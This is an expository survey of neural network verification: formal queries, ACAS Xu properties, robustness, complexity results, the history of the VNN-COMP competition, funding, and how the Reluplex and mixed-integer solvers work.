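# The neural network verification community: its research groups, tools and competitions

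## The question a neural network verifier answers

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as specified on every input in some set. The programs that attempt these proofs are called verifiers. University groups write most of them and have compared them every year since 2020 at a competition called VNN-COMP.

### A fixed function and a claim about it

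Training adjusts a network's weights. When training stops, the weights stay as they are, and what remains is an ordinary function f: a list of numbers goes in and another list comes out. In an image classifier the inputs are pixel intensities and the outputs are scores, one for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the early methods, write each layer as

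z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

Here z_{i−1} holds the values of the previous layer, W_i is a table of weights, b_i is a list of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The most common σ in verified networks is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Everything else is addition and multiplication by constants. This makes f easy to compute at a single point, but it is still hard to prove something about all its values at once.

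(The f of this field is a function over the real numbers. A deployed network computes with rounded numbers, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that the two can behave differently.)

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the standard query as

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

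The specification consists of P, a condition on the inputs, and Q, a condition the outputs must meet whenever the inputs meet P. Both are usually linear. For example, P might give a lower and an upper limit for each input, and Q might require one output to stay below another. A counterexample is an input that meets P but whose output violates Q, and a single counterexample shows that the network does not meet the specification.

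Verifiers generally work on the negated query: is there an x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails? SAT, short for "satisfiable", therefore means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT means that none does, so the property holds. The rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) follow the same convention, and the competition's specification files describe the counterexample, not the desired behaviour.

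Someone has to write down P and Q before verification can start. This requirement separates verification from alignment research, which is work on making advanced AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

### A property of an aircraft controller

The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory for it. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used.

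Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The inputs pass through six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. The network then outputs a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

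Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced the solver of that name, checked ten properties of these networks. The third is easy to put in words: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers, P requires

- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
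- an intruder heading of at least 3.10 radians relative to the aircraft's own, where π would be exactly opposite
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

At those speeds the aircraft close the horizontal gap in less than a second. Q requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not be the lowest of the five. The property covers 42 of the 45 networks, and Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 in just under eight hours of computing time.

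A counterexample does not always mean that the network is faulty. The second property on their list concerned distant, slow intruders, and the solver found counterexamples in 35 networks. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, and the specification had not allowed for it. The eighth property also failed, and its counterexample did expose a fault, a disagreement with the original table.

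### Why testing cannot settle the query

Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that these tests cannot rule out a faulty advisory between the simulated points. Spread evenly over five inputs, 1.5 million points amount to about 17 values for each input. For a small image of 784 pixels, trying just two values per pixel would take 2^784 tests. A failure found in testing settles the query by providing a counterexample, but finding no failure does not prove that none exists.

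Testing a network on a large random sample can suggest that failures are unlikely, which may be good enough for everyday use, but *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) made many researchers doubt this. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly. For each image x, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r, while keeping all pixels in their permitted range. This is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the answer with a standard optimisation routine. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original. They named such inputs adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, changes too small to see made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label every image "ostrich".

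They compared adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. So a network can misclassify images very close to nearly every image in a test set, even though random sampling around those images almost never finds the errors.

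The problem remains after more than a decade of work on attacks and defences. Cordeiro and colleagues call it unresolved, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

### Local robustness

The field's most common specification is local robustness, which came from the study of adversarial examples. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a given δ, if no change to x of size at most δ alters the network's decision. Size usually means the largest change to any single coordinate. In the corresponding query, P is the condition that x′ lies in a small box around x, and Q is the condition that the network assigns x′ the same class as x.

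This property covers only one input and its surroundings, and it does not establish that the original decision was right. A more ambitious specification would cover all pictures of pandas, but nobody can write that set down as a formula. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specification writers therefore use small regions around the examples in a dataset.

The size of the region greatly affects how long verification takes. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five points with five values of δ. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1. At another, the solver found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 and proved that there was none for δ = 0.025, so the largest δ at which the network is robust there lies between the two. They also tried global robustness, which compares two copies of the network on any pair of nearby inputs,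 but could prove it only for small networks.

### Sound and complete

Besides SAT and UNSAT, a verifier may return "unknown" or run out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts.

The two are independent. A program that returned "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the input region, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports UNSAT if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. These answers may well be right most of the time, but they are not proofs, and SobolBox's own description in the report by Ladner and colleagues calls them "high-confidence but unsound".

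Papers define completeness somewhat differently. Szász and colleagues require only that a complete verifier confirm every true property. By that definition, a search for adversarial examples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, though not sound. Comparisons of verifiers usually use a stricter definition, which also requires the correct answer for false properties.

A complete verifier can still run out of time before it reaches an answer. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete, but it timed out on the seventh ACAS Xu property.

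### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show where proofs go wrong. Let x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The claim is that y ≤ 2.5 for all permitted inputs.

Interval arithmetic is the method that takes the least computation. It passes a lower and an upper limit through each step. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie in [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2], and their sum y lies in [0, 4]. It is true that y never exceeds 4, but 4 is more than 2.5, so the bound doesn't prove the claim. It doesn't refute the claim either, because no input has been found with y above 2.5. A sound verifier with only this method has to return "unknown". *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes the same outcome for incomplete methods in general, where the property is true but the bounds are too loose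 to prove it.

The slack arises because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons separately and ignores that they share an input. h1 can equal 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 only when x2 is −1.

An exact answer takes more work. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. Fixing the case for both neurons makes y a linear expression, whose maximum is easy to find.

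| h1 | h2 | y equals | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, for instance at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so the claim holds and the answer is UNSAT. If the claim had been y ≤ 1.9, the same point would have been a counterexample.

### Why exact verification is hard

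The table has four rows because each of the two neurons has two cases. With n ReLUs, there are up to 2^n rows. Linear programming, a standard technique, can handle any single row efficiently, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so its table can have up to 2^300 rows, or about 2 × 10^90.

Many of these combinations can never occur. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) bound the number of regions in which a network is linear. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). This formula gives 4 for the worked example and roughly 10^51 for ACAS Xu, which has 50 neurons in each of six hidden layers. That is far fewer than the number of combinations, but still too many to check one by one. In practice, verification often takes less work than the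 worst case. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons into cases gave bounds that fixed all the others.

Even a cleverer method almost certainly could not avoid the blow-up on every network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it efficiently. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

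The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

1. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Compute "not B" as 1 − b.
3. Compute each clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU keeps it at 1 when several are true.
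4. Add up the clauses. With m clauses, the total is m exactly when all of them are true.

The claim to verify is then that the total never reaches m. Any counterexample gives a solution to the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

There is one gap left. Inputs are real numbers, and setting every input to 1/2 makes every clause come out as 1, whatever the formula. The network therefore needs an extra part that forces each input to be 0 or 1. The part that Katz and colleagues built for this does not work, as Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed: it also lets through values in between. Their replacement is

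ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. A counterexample must now also make this expression zero for every input. They repaired the other half of the proof too. Katz and colleagues had taken the counterexample itself as the short certificate without showing that one with reasonably short numbers always exists. Sälzer and Lange used the list of active and inactive neurons, which leaves only a linear program to solve. The theorem survived.

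NP-completeness applies to searching for a counterexample. Proving that none exists is complete for the complementary class, coNP, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) identifies this as the task of complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an UNSAT result may have no short certificate.

The problem is hard even for some simple networks. Sälzer and Lange showed that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks with one input and four neurons per layer, if they may have many layers. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by listing all the linear regions. But the exponent grows with both numbers,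 and Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, this brute-force listing is essentially optimal in the worst case.

Froese and colleagues also prove that even approximating a network's maximum output to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Interval arithmetic was off by a factor of two on the worked example, which is small by that standard.

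## How the community formed, where it publishes and who pays for it

Researchers usually trace the field back to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, presented at the International Conference on Computer-Aided Verification (CAV). CAV is one of the main conferences in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. Many networks then used smooth, S-shaped activation functions, which are hard for a solver to handle. Pulina and Tacchella replaced each curve with a rougher approximation that a solver could work with. When the solver found a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined the approximation and tried again. This worked for networks with up to about 20 hidden neurons.

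Few others worked on neural network verification at first. In 2019, the organisers of a symposium run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) wrote in their call for papers that there had been "a lack of results and efforts in this area until recently".

### What changed in 2017

Three papers revived the subject in 2017, two of them in the same volume of CAV proceedings. In one, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex and applied it to the ACAS Xu networks. In the other, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues searched the surroundings of an image, layer by layer, for inputs that an image classifier would get wrong. At ATVA, another verification conference, Rüdiger Ehlers combined a solver with linear inequalities that enclose every possible behaviour of a neuron. All three papers are among the four works that Brix,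 Müller and colleagues (2023) cited as examples of verification methods in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, an overview by the competition's organisers.

Two things had changed since 2010. First, ReLU had become the usual activation function, and a solver can handle its two linear cases exactly. Second, researchers had more properties worth proving. The discovery of adversarial examples in 2013 had led to local robustness, a property they could specify for any classifier without asking an expert. ACAS Xu gave them networks with a safety purpose, each with fifteen times as many neurons as the earlier work had managed. These changes appear to have caused the growth, though this is an inference from the content and dates of the papers.

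### Why other fields joined

Solver developers wrote the 2017 papers. Within two years, groups from program analysis, machine learning and control theory were working on the same query.

Program analysts already used abstract interpretation, a technique that computes a set containing every value a program can produce. The trained networks in question are convenient to analyze this way because they have no loops. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues applied the technique to networks in 2018 and published the result at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their paper is the fourth work on the list by Brix and colleagues.

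Machine learning researchers took up verification because they wanted to train networks that provably resist adversarial examples. In a 2018 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Mirman, Gehr and Vechev used abstract interpretation during training. Gowal and colleagues did something similar with interval arithmetic. At NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, Bunel and colleagues showed that several solver-based verifiers were special cases of branch and bound, which splits a query into cases and computes bounds for each.

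Control engineers have long computed which states a physical system can reach. When a neural network controls the system, they also need to know which outputs the network can produce. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, was introduced at a 2015 workshop on continuous and hybrid systems and now competes in VNN-COMP. Since 2019, the hybrid systems community has held a yearly competition category for systems with neural network controllers.

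These groups used different words for fairly similar work. In *NeuralVerification.jl*, Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) collected recent methods in one software package and traced their ideas to reachability analysis, optimisation and search. People also crossed between fields. In February 2018, a researcher who had recently joined the Reluplex group's work took a poster about that work to SysML, a conference on computer systems and machine learning. The accompanying blog post, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks at SysML 2018* (2018), presents Reluplex as one example of the wider idea of exploiting high-level knowledge about a domain.

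### The 2019 symposium and the first competition

The AAAI symposium at Stanford from 25 to 27 March 2019 brought these groups together. Its chairs were Clark Barrett of Stanford, a co-author of Reluplex, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London. In their call for papers, they said they wanted to solve the problem of researchers publishing separately in formal verification, security, systems and AI. Pulina, Katz, Huang and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich sat on the committee. The organisers also accepted papers that had already appeared elsewhere, with only a light review, which made it easy to present results from one field to researchers in another.

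The AAAI programme included two invited talks, one by Suman Jana on training networks that are easier to verify and one by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of DeepMind on the tightness and scalability of verification. Two sessions covered networks inside control loops. The session on tools included Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and a talk by Huan Zhang, who now co-leads the team behind α,β-CROWN. In the last hour, participants discussed benchmark formats, and Barrett and Tacchella agreed to lead an effort to collect benchmarks in a standard format. On 15 April, Barrett sent the first message to vnn-list, the mailing list the community still uses.

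The competition followed in 2020. *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation* (Johnson, 2020) invited tool developers, people with networks to verify, and sponsors. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the competition. They modelled it on existing competitions for software and for hybrid systems, and hoped that shared formats would help as they had helped SMT solvers, which decide whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. The chairs considered the field too young for a ranking, so there was none.

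Eight teams took part. Each ran its tool on its own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors, and Brix and colleagues concede that this made the results incomparable. The teams presented their results in July at a CAV workshop, which was moved online with the rest of the conference (CAV, 2020). Some groups supplied both tools and benchmarks from the start. SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, entered two verifiers, Venus and VeriNet, and contributed three of the benchmark networks (SAIL, 2020).

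### Where researchers publish

The field still has no single publication venue. Research groups can submit papers to formal methods conferences, machine learning conferences or smaller meetings that span the two areas, depending largely on what each paper contributes.

Judging by the reference lists in the competition reports, teams often publish papers about tools at CAV, such as those on Marabou in 2019, NNV in 2020 and 2023, and NeuralSAT in 2025. Papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, more often present a new algorithm or training method. MN-BaB, the ETH Zurich verifier that came second in 2022, grew out of a method paper at ICLR. A CAV paper seems to earn credit for software that others can run, and a machine learning paper for a new idea with measured gains, though this is inferred from what the conferences have accepted, not from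 rules they state.

One group may publish in nearly all of these outlets. In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the NeuralSAT team from George Mason University cites eleven of its own works, all with Hai Duong as first author. Three are NeurIPS papers, including one that is still to appear, and two are in a software engineering journal series. CAV, SAIV (the Symposium on AI Verification) and a computer vision conference have one each. The other three are preprints.

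ICML hosted a separate Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning in 2022 and 2023. The second workshop's organisers wanted to make machine learning researchers more aware of verification and to discuss open problems with people from other backgrounds. Formal methods groups contributed to the workshops. In 2022 the French developers of PyRAT published a method there for choosing how to split an input region, and Johnson co-wrote a poster on verifying and repairing networks. The workshop accepted short, early work and gave its contributors an audience that might never attend CAV.

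The competition has always taken place at CAV, even though many of the methods behind the leading tools come from machine learning. Its organisers have also started to recruit elsewhere, and in January 2026 they ran a half-day session at the main AAAI conference in Singapore where, according to VNN-COMP, participants could practise writing a benchmark and running a verifier.

### How FoMLAS became SAIV

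For several years the field's regular small meeting was FoMLAS, the Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems. According to FoMLAS's *CFP*, Guy Katz and Nina Narodytska chaired the second workshop, held alongside CAV in July 2019, so the first presumably took place in 2018. Albarghouthi, Katz and Narodytska, in *4th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS)*, welcomed work ranging from first concepts to case studies. The workshop remained small, with seven articles on 82 pages in the *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023).

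A second workshop, WOLVERINE (*Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks*), covered related topics. One of its main concerns was how to formulate correctness properties for learned systems. It merged with FoMLAS to form SAIV, which first met under that name in Montreal in July 2024. Katz, Narodytska and Johnson were among the editors of the proceedings, so the people who had run FoMLAS and the competition also helped set up the symposium.

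After the merger, the organisers continued the FoMLAS numbering in their calls for papers, while the publisher restarted its volume numbers at one.

| Year | Meeting | Number in the organisers' announcements | Number in the title of the proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | FoMLAS | 6th | 6th |
| 2024 | SAIV | 7th | First |
| 2025 | SAIV | 8th | Second |
| 2026 | SAIV | 9th | Third |

SAIV 2026 is therefore the ninth meeting in the series and the third under its present name. SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026) uses "9th", whereas Ladner and colleagues write "third". One volume uses both counts. Its cover has "Second International Symposium", but in the *Preface* Giacobbe and Lukina (2026) introduce the "8th International Symposium on AI Verification".

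SAIV is more selective than a typical workshop but still open to unfinished work. For the 2025 meeting, three reviewers read each of the 28 submissions, and the organisers accepted 13 for the proceedings: eight regular papers, four extended abstracts and one case study. Authors could also present work they had published or submitted elsewhere. In 2026, submissions rose to 34. SAIV met that year as part of FLoC, a large gathering of logic and verification conferences, and added a track for papers based on submissions to four of those conferences, including CAV. A group can therefore submit work to CAV first and still discuss it with specialists at SAIV.

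### Credit for entering the competition

Entering VNN-COMP takes a lot of work that does not itself produce a publication. A team has to support the common file formats and a wide range of networks, and make its tool install and run without help. Brix and colleagues report that 13 of the 15 registered tools took part in 2021, but only 11 of 18 did in 2022. They suspect that the effort was too much for many teams.

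Since 2025 the organisers have let participants write a "competition contribution" of four to six pages for the SAIV proceedings, an idea they took from the software verification competition SV-COMP. Wooding (2026) states in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the papers are meant to encourage participation. In both 2025 and 2026 they were due on 15 May, well before the final evaluation, so reviewers could not know how a tool would rank.

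Four teams took up the offer in 2025: NeuralSAT, NNV, PyRAT and SobolBox. SobolBox finished last of the seven ranked tools that year, and its author has a paper in the same proceedings as the others. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) disclose that members of the tool teams formed the committee that reviewed these papers. ThanhVu Nguyen, who chaired the committee, co-wrote the NeuralSAT paper.

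It is unclear whether the competition papers attract entrants. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and eleven in 2026, but each year's proceedings contain four competition papers. The 2026 volume, *AI Verification*, also contains 17 full papers. The additional teams may have had other reasons to enter, and the competition already had at least eleven teams in 2022.

### Who maintains the tools

Students do much of the work on at least some of the leading verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team describes Xiangru Zhong as "student lead" and Huan Zhang as "faculty advisor". The 2025 nnenum team, from Stony Brook University, had one student and one supervisor. The reports do not give the students' degree programs, but most are probably doctoral students, since developing a verifier takes years and can supply the material for a thesis.

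Teams lose members as students leave, as the 2025 and 2026 team lists show. Besides its two leaders, α,β-CROWN had six members in 2025. Only one of them, Duo Zhou, worked on the 2026 entry, although the team thanks four of the others for their contributions to the verifier that year. At nnenum, only the supervisor, Stanley Bak, remained. PyRAT, which comes from the French public research institute CEA-List and one company, kept all three developers. CORA and NeuralSAT also kept their members, so university groups do not always have high turnover.

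Researchers who leave a group can take their knowledge with them. Elena Botoeva, a co-author of the paper behind Imperial's Venus, entered the 2026 competition with a new verifier from the University of Kent. David Shriver, who had worked on an earlier tool at the University of Virginia, entered one without any affiliation. Both described their programs as unfinished. This way of working is a risk for a company that wants to rely on a verifier for ten years, because an academic career rewards a new paper or tool more clearly than the upkeep of an old one. The point about careers is an inference from how academic credit works, and no team gives it as the reason for a tool's decline.

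### Organisers who also compete

Most of the people who run VNN-COMP also compete in it. The 2026 report has nine authors, six of whom were on competing teams: Tobias Ladner with CORA, Konstantin Kaulen with SuperSimple, Bak with nnenum and vibecheck, Nguyen with NeuralSAT, and Johnson and Ben Wooding with NNV and its successor n2v. Six of the eleven organisers listed on the VNN-COMP website in 2025 were on the teams behind four of the seven tools in that year's final ranking.

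Organisers and competitors already overlapped in 2022. Mark Niklas Müller of ETH Zurich was a VNN-COMP organiser that year, and MN-BaB, a method he co-authored, came second. ETH's SRI Lab also paid for all teams' test runs that year.

An organiser could use this position to favour a tool, for example by shaping the rules or by learning about difficult benchmarks early. The documents show no case of anyone doing so. α,β-CROWN won in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026, and no named member of its 2025 or 2026 team is an author of that year's report. The list of participants includes RWTH Aachen University, where two of the 2025 evaluation chairs work, among the institutions behind α,β-CROWN, but the team gives the University of Illinois as the affiliation of all its members. The organisers publish the benchmarks, result files and scoring scripts, so a competitor who suspects unfair treatment can recalculate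 the scores.

The most likely reason for the double role is a shortage of people. Running the competition requires someone who understands verifiers in detail, and nearly everyone who does is building one. The organisers have asked for more helpers in several calls, including the 2026 call.

### Demand from aerospace

Since ACAS Xu, aviation has remained the industry most visibly interested in the field. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint technical report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. "Learning assurance" is EASA's term for the evidence a developer must supply to show that a trained component meets its requirements. An aircraft part needs a regulator's approval before it can fly, so a regulator's interest in formal proofs gives manufacturers a reason to look at verifiers.

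Collins has also contributed its own networks to the competition. One of them, which predicts the remaining useful life of aircraft equipment, has been a benchmark since 2022. Another research company, HRL Laboratories, advertised internships and jobs in formal methods for AI on vnn-list in November 2019. One of its researchers had spoken at the Stanford symposium that spring.

All this is evidence of interest, and it probably influences which problems academics choose. It does not show that any authority requires a proof about a neural network, or that any manufacturer has used one to get a product approved.

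### Who pays

The reports for 2025 and 2026 distinguish research grants from money for the computers on which the competition runs.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | US Air Force research offices, National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA, German Research Foundation | the same four |
| Computing costs | CEA-List, MathWorks | Safe Intelligence, MathWorks |

Most of the research money named there is American, and much of it comes from the military. The Air Force supports the work through its Office of Scientific Research and its Research Laboratory. DARPA, the US defence department's advanced research agency, funds it through a programme on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The NSF, which funds civilian science, is listed with five grants. All the American award numbers are the same in both years, while the German foundation supported a different project each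 time.

This pattern goes back to the early competitions. For the 2020 to 2022 editions, Brix and colleagues also thank the Office of Naval Research and an earlier DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy. The page *Clark Barrett's Publications* on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists the first Marabou paper and the survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues, which links that programme to two of the field's standard references. European groups have their own funding sources. In June 2019, Marta Kwiatkowska used vnn-list to advertise postdoctoral positions at Oxford funded by the European Research Council.

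These acknowledgements cover only the people who wrote the reports and give no sums, so they cannot be used to work out the field's total funding. A team such as α,β-CROWN may have grants that appear only in its own papers. The acknowledgements also do not show that a funder chose any topic. Aircraft and controllers are prominent among the benchmarks, which fits the interests of an air force but also those of the control engineers who joined the field early.

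The sponsors that help pay for computing have closer ties to the competitors. CEA-List was a sponsor in 2025, when its own tool, PyRAT, came third. MathWorks sells MATLAB, which CORA and NNV need to run. Safe Intelligence is a start-up that grew out of research in the field. The organisers offer sponsors a logo on the website and the chance to fund cash prizes, but the published rules don't give sponsors any say in the scoring.

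The final evaluation probably costs little. The rented machines cost around three dollars an hour in 2022. The time limits of all the 2026 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours, so at that price a complete run would have cost less than $6,000 even if all 13 tools had used all the time allowed. Test runs before the deadline add to the cost, and they increase with every new team and benchmark. Ladner and colleagues describe the total cost as high. They have therefore published the evaluation software so that teams can test on their own servers, and are considering moving the whole competition off rented machines.

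## Solver-based verifiers: Reluplex, Marabou and NeuralSAT

A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions, or shows that none exist. Reluplex, Marabou and NeuralSAT are constraint solvers built for verification queries, where any solution is a counterexample. They differ mainly in how they avoid working through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs.

### The two groups

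Reluplex came from a team at Stanford University. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill knew solvers, and Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer had worked on ACAS Xu, which served as the test case. Katz later moved to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the two universities have jointly developed Reluplex's successor, Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version, and 13 of its 17 authors were at one of the two universities. The first author, Haoze Wu, was then at Stanford and is now at Amherst College.

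Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen develop NeuralSAT, a separate project, at George Mason University. Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia co-wrote the paper that introduced it.

### How Reluplex searches

The name Reluplex combines ReLU with simplex, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. Simplex cannot handle a ReLU directly, so Katz and colleagues let the solver temporarily violate the ReLU constraints and correct the violations as it runs.

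1. Each neuron gets two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. The weighted sums between layers become linear equations. The input condition and the violated output condition become limits on variables.
2. Simplex looks for an assignment that satisfies the equations and limits, ignoring the ReLUs. When a variable is outside its limits, the solver moves it back and adjusts others to keep the equations true.
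3. If a neuron's two values do not match, the solver changes one of them to fit the other. This may push other variables outside their limits, which sends the solver back to step 2.
4. After five repairs of the same neuron, the solver splits the query into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.

The answer is SAT as soon as everything fits, and UNSAT once every case has ended in a contradiction.

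A small example from the paper needs no split. The network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between 0 and 1, and the query is whether the output can be at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. The solver raises the output to 0.5. Since the output is the sum of the two neurons' values after ReLU, the solver then raises the first of these to 0.5. That neuron now has 0 before its ReLU and 0.5 after, so the solver raises the value before to 0.5 as well. The equations for the hidden layer then make x equal to 0.5 and the second neuron's input −0.5, which is consistent with its ReLU output of 0. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

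Reluplex also tightens the bounds on variables during the search. If a neuron's input is always positive, the neuron is active and needs no split. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current case is impossible, and the solver works out which split caused the contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver can undo the last three at once.

### The 2017 experiments

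Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under 10 seconds and the other in 93 seconds. Among the SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in a second each and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, it was fast until it had to split the problem into cases. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison tested finding counterexamples but not proving that none exist.

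The ten safety properties were much harder. Times are totals over all the networks in a row.

| Property | Networks | Answer | Time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | UNSAT | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | 4 | timeout | | |
| 2 | 35 | SAT | 23 hours | 284,515 |
| 2 | 1 | UNSAT | 8 minutes | 88,388 |
| 3 | 42 | UNSAT | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | UNSAT | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | UNSAT | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
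| 6 | 1 | UNSAT | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 | timeout | | |
| 8 | 1 | SAT | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | UNSAT | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | UNSAT | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

Excluding the timeouts, this comes to about ten days of computing. All the networks have 300 ReLUs, but property 4 took about five minutes per network and property 6 took 50 hours on a single one, so network size is a poor guide to proof time. The nested splits went 21 to 69 levels deep on average, far short of 300, so the repairs and tighter limits saved a great deal of work. But in most rows Reluplex performed only about two to five splits per second.

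### Mixed-integer programming

A close alternative is to leave the search to an optimiser such as Gurobi. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each ReLU an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z is the value before the ReLU, h the value after, and z lies between l and u, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

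When a = 0, the constraints force h to be 0, and when a = 1, they force h to equal z. The encoding is exact, and the optimiser chooses which a to fix first.

The limits l and u strongly affect how long a query takes. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the neuron is stable: it stays active or inactive over the whole input region and needs no a. Tjeng and colleagues therefore computed limits with interval arithmetic first, and used slower linear programs only for neurons that might still turn out to be stable. On one handwritten-digit classifier, a query took 3.5 seconds on average. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. Earlier mixed-integer verifiers had used such symmetric limits.

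This probably helps explain why Gurobi did so badly in the Reluplex experiments. The queries also differed, because small regions around images leave many more neurons stable than the wide ranges of the ACAS Xu properties. Tjeng and colleagues' method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change to an image, although they took the Reluplex times from another group's paper.

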